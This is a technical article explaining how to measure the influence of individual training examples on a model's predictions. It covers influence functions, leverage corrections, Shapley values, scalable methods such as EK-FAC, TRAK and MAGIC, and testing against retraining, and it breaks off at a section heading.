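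| Removed point | Prediction after retraining | Influence function's prediction | Leave-one-out effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,2) | 0.923 | 0.929 | −0.077 | −0.071 |
| B (2,3) | 0.800 | 0.857 | −0.200 | −0.143 |
| C (3,2) | 1.600 | 1.214 | +0.600 | +0.214 |

A is the nearest neighbour, because it has the same input as the test case, but it has the least influence, while C is the farthest away and has the most. The line misses all three points by exactly 1, so their influence differs only because their inputs differ. A point farther from the origin has more effect on the slope of a line through the origin.

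The estimates have the right signs and rank the three points correctly, but they are too small by 7% for A, 29% for B and 64% for C.

### Why the estimate is worst for C

The error comes from step 2, which ignores that removing an example also removes its curvature from the loss. C accounts for 18 of the total curvature of 28, but the influence function still divides C's gradient by 28. Without C the total is 10, and 6/10 gives the exact answer of 0.6.

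Statisticians call this kind of share an example's leverage. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as a measure of whether an example's input is an outlier. In the three-point model, the leverage is *x*²/14, and the exact change is the estimate divided by 1 − *x*²/14. For C, that is 0.214 divided by 5/14, or 0.6. Hu, Hu and colleagues show in *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) that the same correction applies to every least-squares regression, and that without it an influence function can pick the wrong example as the most influential.

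This happens with the five house sales. The two largest leave-one-out effects were +€97,500 for the 300 m² sale and −€41,500 for the 150 m² sale. The influence function estimates them at about +€26,400 and −€33,100, which reverses their order, so a developer who relied on the estimates would look first at the 150 m² sale instead of the 300 m² one. The estimate captures only 27% of the 300 m² sale's effect because that sale has a leverage of 0.73.

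The leverages in a least-squares model add up to its number of parameters. When there are far more examples than parameters, most leverages are tiny and the plain estimate is accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, studied models with fewer examples per parameter. They trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the model. The influence function typically underestimated the effect of the removal. Dividing each example's estimate by 1 minus a version of leverage adapted to logistic regression brought the estimates close to the results of retraining, with little extra computation. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images, each represented by 2,048 numbers, the plain estimate was accurate only when training strongly penalised large parameters.

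A second error can arise if the quantity of interest is a loss instead of a prediction. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) gives the formulas for an example's effect on its own squared loss. By those formulas, the influence function estimates that removing C would raise the loss on C by 1.29, but the actual increase is 6.84, from 1 to 7.84. Correcting for leverage raises the estimate to 3.6. The remaining gap is there because the squared loss is curved and the estimate is a straight-line approximation.

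### Which sign means "helpful"

Different works attach opposite signs to the same effect. Suppose that the true answer at *x* = 1 is 1.5. Removing C moves the prediction from 1 to 1.6, which is closer to the truth, so C was harmful. Koh and Liang's formula for the test loss measures the effect of adding weight to an example, and it gives C a score of +0.643, because more weight on C would increase the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues write the formula for removing weight, which gives C a score of −0.643. (Multiplying by 1/*n*, here 1/3, turns either number into an estimate for the whole example.)

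The sign can also depend on whether the target is the prediction or the loss. Removing C, for example, raises the prediction and lowers the loss. If positive scores go to examples that support the prediction, the influence on a predicted number has the opposite sign to the leave-one-out effect. Anyone who takes scores from a software library should check its sign convention on a case with a known answer, since misreading the sign would make the strongest evidence against a prediction look like the strongest evidence for it.

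### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the estimates on logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model had misclassified and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, in either direction. They retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and they report that this held for other test images.

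They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digits. Its training had not converged after 500,000 steps. Its Hessian was not positive definite (the loss did not curve upwards in every direction), so they used damping with λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

This result was encouraging for a network that violated the assumptions, but the test was fairly easy. Koh and Liang measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, which keeps the new model close to the old one. They also used the estimates to choose which images to remove, so the comparison would have missed any image with a large real effect but a small estimated one. The network had only 2,616 parameters, which makes the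 result weak evidence about modern networks, where later retraining tests have found serious failures.

Koh and Liang also found that the estimate can be inaccurate when the loss is not smooth. For a linear support vector machine, a classifier whose standard loss has a sharp corner, the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removal. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining reached 0.95.

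### Two models that recognise the same fish

Koh and Liang then used influence to compare how two models reached the same correct answer. Both models were trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was Inception v3, a large image network, with every layer frozen except the last. The other was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which compares images by the distance between their pixels. They picked a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly and calculated the influence of every training image on each model's prediction for it.

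For the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell almost to zero as its pixel distance from the test photograph grew. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and both fish and dogs could help or hurt. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs that the model represented very differently from the test fish.

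A training image of a dog can help a model recognise a fish, because learning to identify one class also affects how the model treats the other. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes this point about tasks such as picking out images of cats. A nearest-neighbour explanation would be unlikely to include the dog image, though it may be among the images that contributed most to the correct answer.

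Koh and Liang concluded from the two most helpful images for each model that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially. That is plausible, but it rests on their reading of four pictures for a single test photograph. They measured distance in pixels, so we can't tell from the experiment how much Inception's influential images differ from its nearest neighbours in a hidden layer. They also froze the earlier layers, so the influence scores cover only the training of the last layer on 1,800 photographs, not the pretraining.

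Their experiment on handwritten 1s and 7s compares influence with similarity more directly. In logistic regression, the influence formula contains something like a dot product between the training image and the test image, but it also gives more weight to training images with a high loss and uses the inverse Hessian to account for the rest of the data. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of those 7s turned out to be harmful when the inverse Hessian was included.

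### Duplicates and the meaning of zero

Suppose a program gives each new scan the label of the most similar training scan. For one new scan, the closest match is a malignant case that the hospital stored twice by mistake, and the next closest after the two copies is benign. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because if one is deleted the other still decides the label, even though deleting both would change the label to benign.

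Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show the same problem with a classifier that takes a vote among five neighbours. In their small example, only three training points had a non-zero leave-one-out effect, and none did after they duplicated the whole dataset.

Removing a training example can also have little effect when the remaining examples are similar to it but not exact copies, such as a scan of the same patient taken a week later, or dozens of routine cases from which the model learns the same thing. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* considers a test example that is a copy of a training example and lies well away from the boundary between two classes. Removing the original may barely change the prediction because other examples support the same answer, even though most people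 would expect the original to be the main reason for it. The paper concludes that leave-one-out is not a gold standard for influence.

That conclusion is right if "influence" means everything that contributed to a prediction. A leave-one-out effect measures only how the prediction changes when one example is removed and all the others are kept. An effect of zero shows only that the rest of the data was enough to produce the same prediction, so it would be a mistake to tell a patient on that basis that her record was irrelevant.

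### Removing groups

The obvious response is to remove similar examples together. For *c* identical copies of an example in a least-squares regression, Hu and colleagues give the exact relation between removing all of them and removing one:

effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = *c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*),

where *h* is the leverage of each copy. This is always more than *c*, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches 1/*c*. In the case of the duplicated 300 m² house sale, each copy has a leverage of 0.42, so deleting both has 7.4 times the effect of deleting one.

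Removing a group of examples can also have effects that no single removal would suggest. In the three-point example, removing B lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.8, but if C has already been removed, removing B raises it from 1.6 to 2. Removing B and C raises the prediction more than removing any other pair, but someone choosing points by their individual effects would never pick B. Hu and colleagues recommend an adaptive search, which removes the top-scoring example, recalculates the scores and repeats. This takes more computation than using fixed scores, but it finds B and C here and did better in their experiments on real data and on small neural networks.

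Influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its members, so they ignore these interactions. Koh and Liang left open how well this would work for large groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues later tested it in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups shared a feature or came from one cluster, and others consisted of examples with similar influence. They then retrained a logistic regression model without each group.

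The sums were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well. The rank correlation with the actual effects, where 1 means an identical order, was between 0.89 and 0.99. This surprised Koh and colleagues, who had expected clusters of interchangeable examples to weaken the agreement. The group sizes varied a hundredfold, so some of the agreement may arise only because larger groups have larger effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the agreement does not hold. On this evidence, summed scores are useful for deciding which of several data sources to investigate first, but not for estimating how much the prediction would change without one of them.

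### Averaging over subsets

Another response to redundancy is to measure what an example adds to smaller training sets, where its duplicates may be missing. If we add the training examples one at a time and retrain the model after each, an example's Shapley value is the average change in the result when we add it, taken over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised the measure in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. They showed that, up to a constant factor, it is the only score that meets three conditions: examples that never change the result get zero, interchangeable examples get equal scores, and an example's scores for separate test cases add up to its score for all of them together.

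The Banzhaf value is a close relative that takes a plain average over all subsets of the other examples. The Shapley value instead gives each subset size the same total weight, so very small and very large subsets count for more. For the three-point model, if a model with no training data predicts 0, the scores are:

| Point | Change when added last | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
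| A (1,2) | +0.077 | +0.731 | +0.578 |
| B (2,3) | +0.200 | +0.543 | +0.389 |
| C (3,2) | −0.600 | −0.274 | −0.428 |

The first column is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed. By that measure A matters least, but it has the largest Shapley value. Almost all of that value comes from the orders in which A is added first and raises the prediction from 0 to 2. The starting value of 0 is also arbitrary. If the untrained model predicted 1, every Shapley value would fall by 0.333, and C's would become the largest in absolute value. However, Shapley values add up to the total change in the prediction, here from 0 to 1, which makes them suitable for dividing credit or payment.

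Averaging gives duplicates a nonzero score. In the example with the two malignant scans, each copy gets half the credit for their joint effect. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the general version for a simplified model in which any one of *m* interchangeable examples is enough. The leave-one-out effect of each is zero, and the Shapley value of each is the group's value divided by *m*. However, an example can now score low just because many others are similar to it. In a toy dataset of eight points in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the one point on its own got the highest Shapley value, and points in larger clusters got lower values.

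Zhang and colleagues found another weakness in Shapley values. When they added randomly labelled points far from the test points, the combined Shapley value of the original data fell by more than 25%, while the Banzhaf values stayed the same.

Both averages also take a lot of computation. A thousand training examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and each needs its own model. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the examples, and stop partway through each order when further examples no longer make much difference. Even so, a single order can take hundreds of training runs.

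To explain one prediction, removing a group of examples is usually better than computing Shapley values. It supports a plain statement about the model in use, such as "without these six scans the answer would have been benign", whereas a Shapley value averages over many models that nobody would use. Deciding which examples belong in the group is difficult, but the nearest-neighbour search can help. A developer can find training examples whose hidden vectors nearly coincide with that of a cited scan, delete them all and retrain once.

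## Computing influence in large networks

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a network with 2,616 parameters, whose Hessian has about 6.8 million entries and fits in 27 megabytes. The Hessian of a language model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries and would fill four million terabytes. Storing the gradients is also difficult, because the formula needs one for every training example. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, put a single gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model at about 4.7 gigabytes, so the gradients of 1,000 training examples take up 4.7 terabytes.

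Developers therefore have to simplify or replace the formula (1/*n*) *v* · *H*⁻¹*g*. They can approximate the inverse Hessian, leave it out, compress the gradients, or follow the training run instead of relying on the final parameters. The best choice depends on the size of the model and the number of queries (predictions to explain). Some methods repeat almost all their work for each query, while others do most of it once and then answer further queries quickly.

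### Iterative solvers

Because *H* is symmetric, *v* · *H*⁻¹*g* equals (*H*⁻¹*v*) · *g*. A developer can therefore compute *s* = *H*⁻¹*v* once per query and take its dot product with every training gradient. Finding *s* means solving *Hs* = *v*. This doesn't require writing out *H*, only multiplying it by vectors, and standard software can do each multiplication in about the time it takes to compute a few gradients.

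Conjugate gradient, a classic algorithm for such equations, improves a first guess step by step, with each direction chosen so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Each step multiplies *H* by a vector, which takes a pass through the whole training set. The exact answer could take as many steps as there are parameters, so developers stop early and accept an approximate one.

LiSSA makes each step cheaper by estimating *H* from a small random batch of examples. It repeats the update

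*s* ← *v* + (*I* − *H*)*s*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. When *s* stops changing, *Hs* must equal *v*. With a single parameter, *H* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, the correct answer is 2, and *s* goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. With *H* = 0.01 the correct answer is 100, but after 100 updates *s* has only reached 64. The errors are largest where the loss is nearly flat, and those are the directions in which a training example can move the parameters furthest. If the curvature is negative or greater than 2, the updates grow without limit, so the developer has to add damping and scale the loss down.

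Both algorithms must be rerun for every query. Arnoldi iteration instead finds the directions of greatest curvature once and discards the rest, but scoring with it can still take a lot of compute. In a test on a model with about 1.6 million parameters, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that scoring with Arnoldi took about 120 times as much compute as scoring with EK-FAC, a method described below.

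### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves out the Hessian. In plain gradient descent, a training step on one example moves the parameters by −η*g*, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and *g* is the example's gradient. If the query's loss has the gradient *g*′, this step lowers that loss by about η*g* · *g*′. TracIn adds up these amounts over several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

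TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of η *g* · *g*′.

Suppose a developer has saved two checkpoints, both at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Checkpoint | Training example's gradient | Query's gradient | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.20 |
| Second | (0.5, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | **0.25** |

The positive total means that training on this example should have lowered the query's loss. Using the second checkpoint alone would give 0.05. This single-checkpoint version, known as Grad-Dot, takes less computation, but like an influence function, it scores examples that the network learned early as unimportant, because their gradients are close to zero by the end of training. Including earlier checkpoints can capture their effect.

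TracIn's score doesn't account for what happens after each training step, so it is the same even if later examples undo the change or would have produced it anyway. Examples with large gradients also tend to dominate the ranking. Some developers therefore use cosine similarity instead of the dot product. In the table, cosine similarity falls only from 0.45 to 0.32 between the checkpoints, while the dot product falls to a quarter of its value. TracIn needs every training example's gradient at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints take ten times as much compute as one.

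### EK-FAC

EK-FAC keeps an approximate Hessian but treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature interactions between layers. It also replaces the Hessian with a related matrix built from gradients, such as the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, which never has negative curvature, as Deng and colleagues explain in their survey.

The method relies on the structure of gradients in a linear layer, which multiplies its input vector *a* by a matrix of weights. If *g* now stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights is the matrix *ga*ᵀ, whose entries are products of one number from *g* and one from *a*. The computation has five steps:

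1. Run training examples through the network and, for each layer, average *aa*ᵀ to get a matrix *A* and *gg*ᵀ to get a matrix *G*.
2. Find the eigenvectors of *A* and *G*, which together give a set of directions for the layer's weights.
3. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions. This is the estimated curvature there.
4. Express the query's gradient in these directions and divide each component by its curvature plus a damping constant.
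5. Take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the full curvature matrix would take 1.1 million gigabytes. *A* and *G* together take 0.29 gigabytes, which is still over four times as much as the layer's weights.

An older method, K-FAC, skips the third step and multiplies the eigenvalues of *A* and *G* instead. This assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently. For example, a layer with one weight might have two training examples, with inputs of 1 and 3 and output gradients of 3 and 1. Each example then has a weight gradient of 3, so the average squared gradient is 9. EK-FAC measures this average directly, but K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, both 5, and gets 25. Dividing by 25 instead of 9 would shrink the estimated influence by almost two-thirds.

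*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use EK-FAC for influence functions, and the first to apply them to language models with at least 810 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues set the damping constant in each layer to a tenth of the average curvature. They also restricted the calculation to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. In the small-model test that included Arnoldi, this restriction cut scoring time by about a quarter but barely reduced set-up time, and it made the scores somewhat less accurate. The time saved may be larger in other models, but a query about how the network connects distant words might depend on the omitted layers.

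EK-FAC requires only the final parameters, and the same curvature estimate works for all queries. Calculating the training gradients takes the most compute, and the developer must repeat it for every new batch of queries unless it has stored them.

### Projecting and storing the gradients

Random projection makes it practical to store a gradient for each training example. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. If that vector has 4,096 numbers, a 4.7-gigabyte gradient shrinks to 16 kilobytes.

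The dot products of projected vectors match the original dot products on average. The gradients (1,2) and (2,0) from the first checkpoint have a dot product of 2. A projection can reduce each gradient to a single number by adding its two coordinates or by subtracting the second from the first. Adding gives 3 and 2, with a product of 6. Subtracting gives −1 and 2, with a product of −2. The two products average 2, but each is far from 2 on its own. Using thousands of random combinations reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

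TRAK then treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the projected gradients of its output. For a training example with the projected gradient φ and a query with φ′, the score is

φ′ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ × (1 − *p*),

where the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all training examples and *p* is the probability that the model gave the example's correct label. The matrix to invert has only 4,096 rows and takes up 67 megabytes. TRAK averages its scores over several trained models to reduce noise, which multiplies the set-up cost.

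The random matrix is itself very large, because it needs a column for every parameter. LoGra, a later method, projects *a* and *g* separately before multiplying them. Reducing each to 64 numbers still gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for the layer. For the layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the two random matrices have about 655,000 entries in total, compared with 69 billion for projecting the layer's whole gradient. LoRIF compresses the result further by storing a low-rank version, which at rank 1 takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096.

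Sometimes a developer can save space without any approximation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, store *a* and *g* for each token when that takes less room than the full gradient. In the same layer, this holds for texts of up to 1,638 tokens. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then

sum over pairs of tokens of (*a* · *a*′)(*g* · *g*′),

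with one token from each example. Since *a* is the hidden vector that enters the layer, each term is the similarity of two hidden vectors multiplied by the similarity of two output gradients. Two tokens with similar hidden vectors can therefore contribute nothing, or count against each other, if their losses pull the layer's output in different directions. A nearest-neighbour search uses only the first factor.

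### Using a subset of the parameters

Instead of projecting the whole gradient, a developer can use the gradients of a few parts of the network. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 113 components (the word-embedding layer and the weight matrices in the other layers). They paraphrased 988 of its fine-tuning examples and shortlisted five candidates for each paraphrase with BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words. They then checked whether the paraphrase's gradient was more similar to the original's than to those of the other candidates.

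The full gradient found the right original 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, and accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. Several kinds of component did slightly better on their own. The best, a type of matrix in the MLP layers, averaged 25.6%. Hinterleitner and colleagues then built a subset by repeatedly adding whichever component improved accuracy most. They report that this subset beat both the full gradient and random projection, and took less computation than projection.

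This is a good reason to test components before using all of them, but it is weaker evidence about influence. The greedy search selects components that do well at this retrieval task, and a subset that recognises paraphrases may not predict the effect of removing a training example. In the harder version, it also isn't clear that the original should rank first, because the model's answer may depend more on other training data.

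### Following the training run

A more direct approach is to calculate how a change at one training step carries through to the end. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for plain gradient descent. If the model used an example at some step, leaving it out of that step changes the query's final loss by about

η *g*′ · *Pg*,

where *g* is the example's gradient at that step, *g*′ is the query's gradient at the end, and *P* is the product of a factor (*I* − η*H*) for every later step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step leaves 80% of the change, so only 11% survives after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 99% survives. TracIn leaves out *P* and counts both changes in full.

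SOURCE, proposed by Bae and colleagues in 2024, approximates *P*. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes another software library, explains that SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. The developer needs a Hessian approximation for every segment, so SOURCE takes a few times as much computation as a method that uses only the final parameters.

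*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and treats the final prediction as a function of those weights. It then differentiates backwards through the whole training run, just as ordinary training differentiates backwards through the layers of a network. One backward run gives the derivative for every training example at once, and the sum of the derivatives for a group estimates the effect of removing that group.

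The backward run needs the model's state at every step, in reverse order, and storing all these states would take too much space. As *GUILD* (2026) describes, the algorithm saves some checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them to recover the other states. Quirke and colleagues offer two ways to do this. For a run of *N* steps, the original scheme needs disk space proportional to log *N* and compute proportional to *N* log *N*. Their alternative reduces the compute to be proportional to *N* but needs space proportional to √*N*, so a run of 10,000 steps requires on the order of 100 checkpoints.

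MAGIC's derivative is exact, but its prediction about removal is still an extrapolation. In the three-point model, point C accounts for most of the curvature, and MAGIC's prediction for it is as far off as the influence function's. MAGIC does much better in large networks, where a single example rarely accounts for so much of the curvature. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the weights of the examples have smooth effects. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures must be modified to meet this condition. MAGIC also explains only one run, and a run with a different random seed might respond differently.

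MAGIC's main drawback is that every query takes another backward run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by combining queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward run on a weighted sum of queries returns the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper's method, SPELL, chooses informative combinations and reconstructs the individual scores approximately. With 50 runs for 500 queries, a tenfold reduction, SPELL kept only 37% to 39% of MAGIC's rank correlation with retraining when 1% of the data was removed.

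The optimiser matters too. Older formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that ranked examples more accurately in all their tests. On GPT-2, a small language model, Liu and colleagues found the AdamW version about as accurate as MAGIC and faster.

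All these methods need checkpoints from the training run. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final parameters, so outsiders can apply the methods to these models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids inverting the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model. Apart from the sign convention, a training example's influence is the covariance between its loss and the query's result across these versions, which measures how much the two tend to rise and fall together.

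For example, the total loss of the three-point model has a curvature of 28, so sampling the slope θ with probability proportional to exp(−total loss) gives a spread of 1/√28 = 0.189 around the trained value of 1. Suppose we draw 0.811 and 1.189. The prediction at *x* = 1 is θ itself, and C's loss is 0.19 for the first draw and 2.46 for the second. Both are below their averages in the first draw and above them in the second, the prediction by 0.189 and the loss by 1.134. Their covariance is therefore 0.189 × 1.134 = 0.214, which matches the influence function's estimate but doesn't require dividing by the Hessian.

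In a large network, Kreer and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes ordinary training steps on small batches, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. The pull keeps the samples from drifting away in the flat directions that make the Hessian non-invertible. It works much like damping, so the developer still has to choose a constant that affects the result.

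Each draw requires computing the loss on every training example and query, but not a separate gradient for each example. Many queries can share the same draws, but with too few draws the covariances are noisy. In slides for the 2026 conference, the researchers list limits of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and say that how to choose the settings is still an open question.

### Training an encoder to imitate influence scores

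If the training set is large enough, computing even one gradient per example takes too much compute. A developer can then compute influence for a small sample and train a second, smaller network to predict the rest. This network, called an encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two vectors is the estimated influence.

AirRep (Sun and colleagues, 2025) learns from the results of thousands of small training runs. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses gradients instead. It computes the cosine similarity between training and query gradients for a sample of examples, then trains an encoder to reproduce the resulting rankings. To save compute, it uses only the gradients of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers can train in place of the whole model.

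With a 4-billion-parameter target model, Influcoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra. In a search for toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, it took 126 seconds plus 247 seconds of set-up, while LESS, which uses adapter gradients directly, took 4,801 seconds. Influcoder's results were slightly worse than LESS's but better than those of an encoder without this training.

Kachler and colleagues report that performance drops significantly on kinds of data absent from the encoder's training. The encoder also learns from a score that omits the Hessian, so even if it matches the rankings perfectly, it can reproduce their errors. An explanation from Influcoder is a nearest-neighbour search in another network's hidden vectors, and whether it measures influence depends on how well that network imitates the original scores.

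### Software and costs in 2026

Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC and SOURCE. It can store projected gradients on disk in a searchable nearest-neighbour index. Dattri-LLM can record gradients during an existing training run without changes to the training code. Both tools support EK-FAC and gradient dot products.

On one machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors, Quirke and colleagues used Bergson to compute gradient dot products for a 72-billion-parameter model and to run EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter one. They also ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, using adapters to reduce the computing resources needed.

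Liu and colleagues ran dattri-LLM's version of EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 processors. It scored 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second on the largest model and 337 per second on one with 0.5 billion parameters. At those rates, scoring a billion training tokens would take about four days for the larger model and 1.6 hours for the smaller one. Scoring a trillion tokens for the larger model would take about 11 years on the same four processors.

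The comparison with other libraries was not always on equal terms, because Liu and colleagues reduced *a* and *g* to 64 numbers each before estimating the curvature, while Bergson used the full vectors for EK-FAC. The 110-billion figure therefore applies to a compressed approximation. On average, dattri-LLM was still 3.8 times as fast as LogIX, a library with the same compression, for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

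Quirke and colleagues advise developers to use the method that comes closest to differentiating through the whole of training, within the resources they have. This suits a few important predictions, but a service that explains thousands of predictions a day needs a method that reuses computation across predictions. The sizes below are a rough guide based on these tests, and the limits depend on hardware and the amount of training data.

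| Method | Suitable model size | Suitable number of queries | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient, LiSSA | Small networks | A few | A new solution for each query |
| TracIn | Up to about 110 billion parameters with one checkpoint, less with several | A few, or many with stored gradients | Saved checkpoints and learning rates |
| EK-FAC | Up to about 14 billion, or 110 billion with projection | Tens to hundreds, in batches | Final parameters and a pass over the training data |
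| TRAK, LoGra | Billions | Thousands, including later ones | Storage for projected gradients |
| SOURCE | Somewhat smaller than for EK-FAC | Tens to hundreds, in batches | Several checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Up to about 7 billion with adapters | One or a few | Control of the whole training run |
| Bayesian influence function | Up to about 3 billion | Many at once | Enough draws and well-chosen settings |
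| AirRep, Influcoder | Billions (Influcoder tested at 4 billion) | Thousands | Training data for the encoder that resembles later queries |

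## Checking influence estimates against retraining

EK-FAC, TRAK and similar methods rank the training examples for any prediction, and a bad ranking looks much like a good one. If numerical noise puts a malignant scan at the top of the list, a doctor may find it as convincing as a scan that shaped the prediction. The direct test is to change the training data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in the prediction with the change the scores implied. Researchers who have run this test on neural networks got very different results depending on what they removed and how they retrained.

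### Choosing what to remove

The simplest test is leave-one-out retraining. But one example among thousands usually has a tiny effect, which random variation between training runs can hide.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed the influence of every training example on every test example for *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Measuring it by leave-one-out retraining would have taken far too much computation, so they estimated a closely related quantity by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each training example, they compared the accuracy of the models trained with it and the models trained without it, so every model contributed to the estimate for every example.

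If a developer trains 1,000 models on random halves of the data, each example is in the training set of about 500 of them. The example's effect can be estimated as the difference between the average output of the models trained with it and the average output of those trained without it. If the output varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, this difference has a standard error of about 0.006, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.02 but not one of 0.002. The estimate also differs slightly from a leave-one-out effect because the rest of the training data varies too, as it does for a Banzhaf value.

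*Datamodels* (2022) fits a linear model to the results of such runs. The linear model gives each training example a weight and predicts the output of a network trained on a subset by adding up the weights of the examples in that subset. The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10 on subsets they had not used for fitting. For each subset they trained 100 networks and averaged their outputs, and the predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. So adding up one score per example can work well for a deep network, at least for random subsets and average outputs. If influence functions do badly on a similar test, the additive form of the scores is probably not the main reason.

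### The linear datamodelling score

The linear datamodelling score applies the same idea to any attribution method:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the method's scores to predict the output of a model trained on it.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output for the query.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. With several queries, average the results.

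Suppose a developer does this with four subsets and uses the loss on one scan as the output.

| Subset | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *m* is the number of subsets and *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here *S* = 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

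A random ranking of four subsets would score at least 0.8 one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings do. With 50 subsets, a random ranking would almost never score that high, because its score has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The score also doesn't measure scale. The predicted losses in the table span 0.03 and the actual ones span 0.80, so the method would be useless for judging whether a removal would change the diagnosis.

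The score also depends on how much data is removed. In the three-point model, the influence function scores 1 when one point is removed but only 0.5 when two are, because it leaves out the interaction between B and C.

Randomness in training limits the score even for a perfect method. Ilyas and Engstrom split a method's expected squared error into two parts. The first is the gap between its prediction and the average output of models trained on a given subset of the data, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variation between those models, which no prediction based on the data alone can remove. If this variation is as large as the variation in average output between subsets, even perfect predictions of the average have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the outputs of single runs. Averaging 100 runs per subset, as in *Datamodels*, raises the limit to 0.995. *TRAK*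 (2023), which compares several attribution methods by this score, describes datamodels as an "oracle" of sorts for it because they are fitted to the same kind of data that the score uses.

### Depth, width and weight decay

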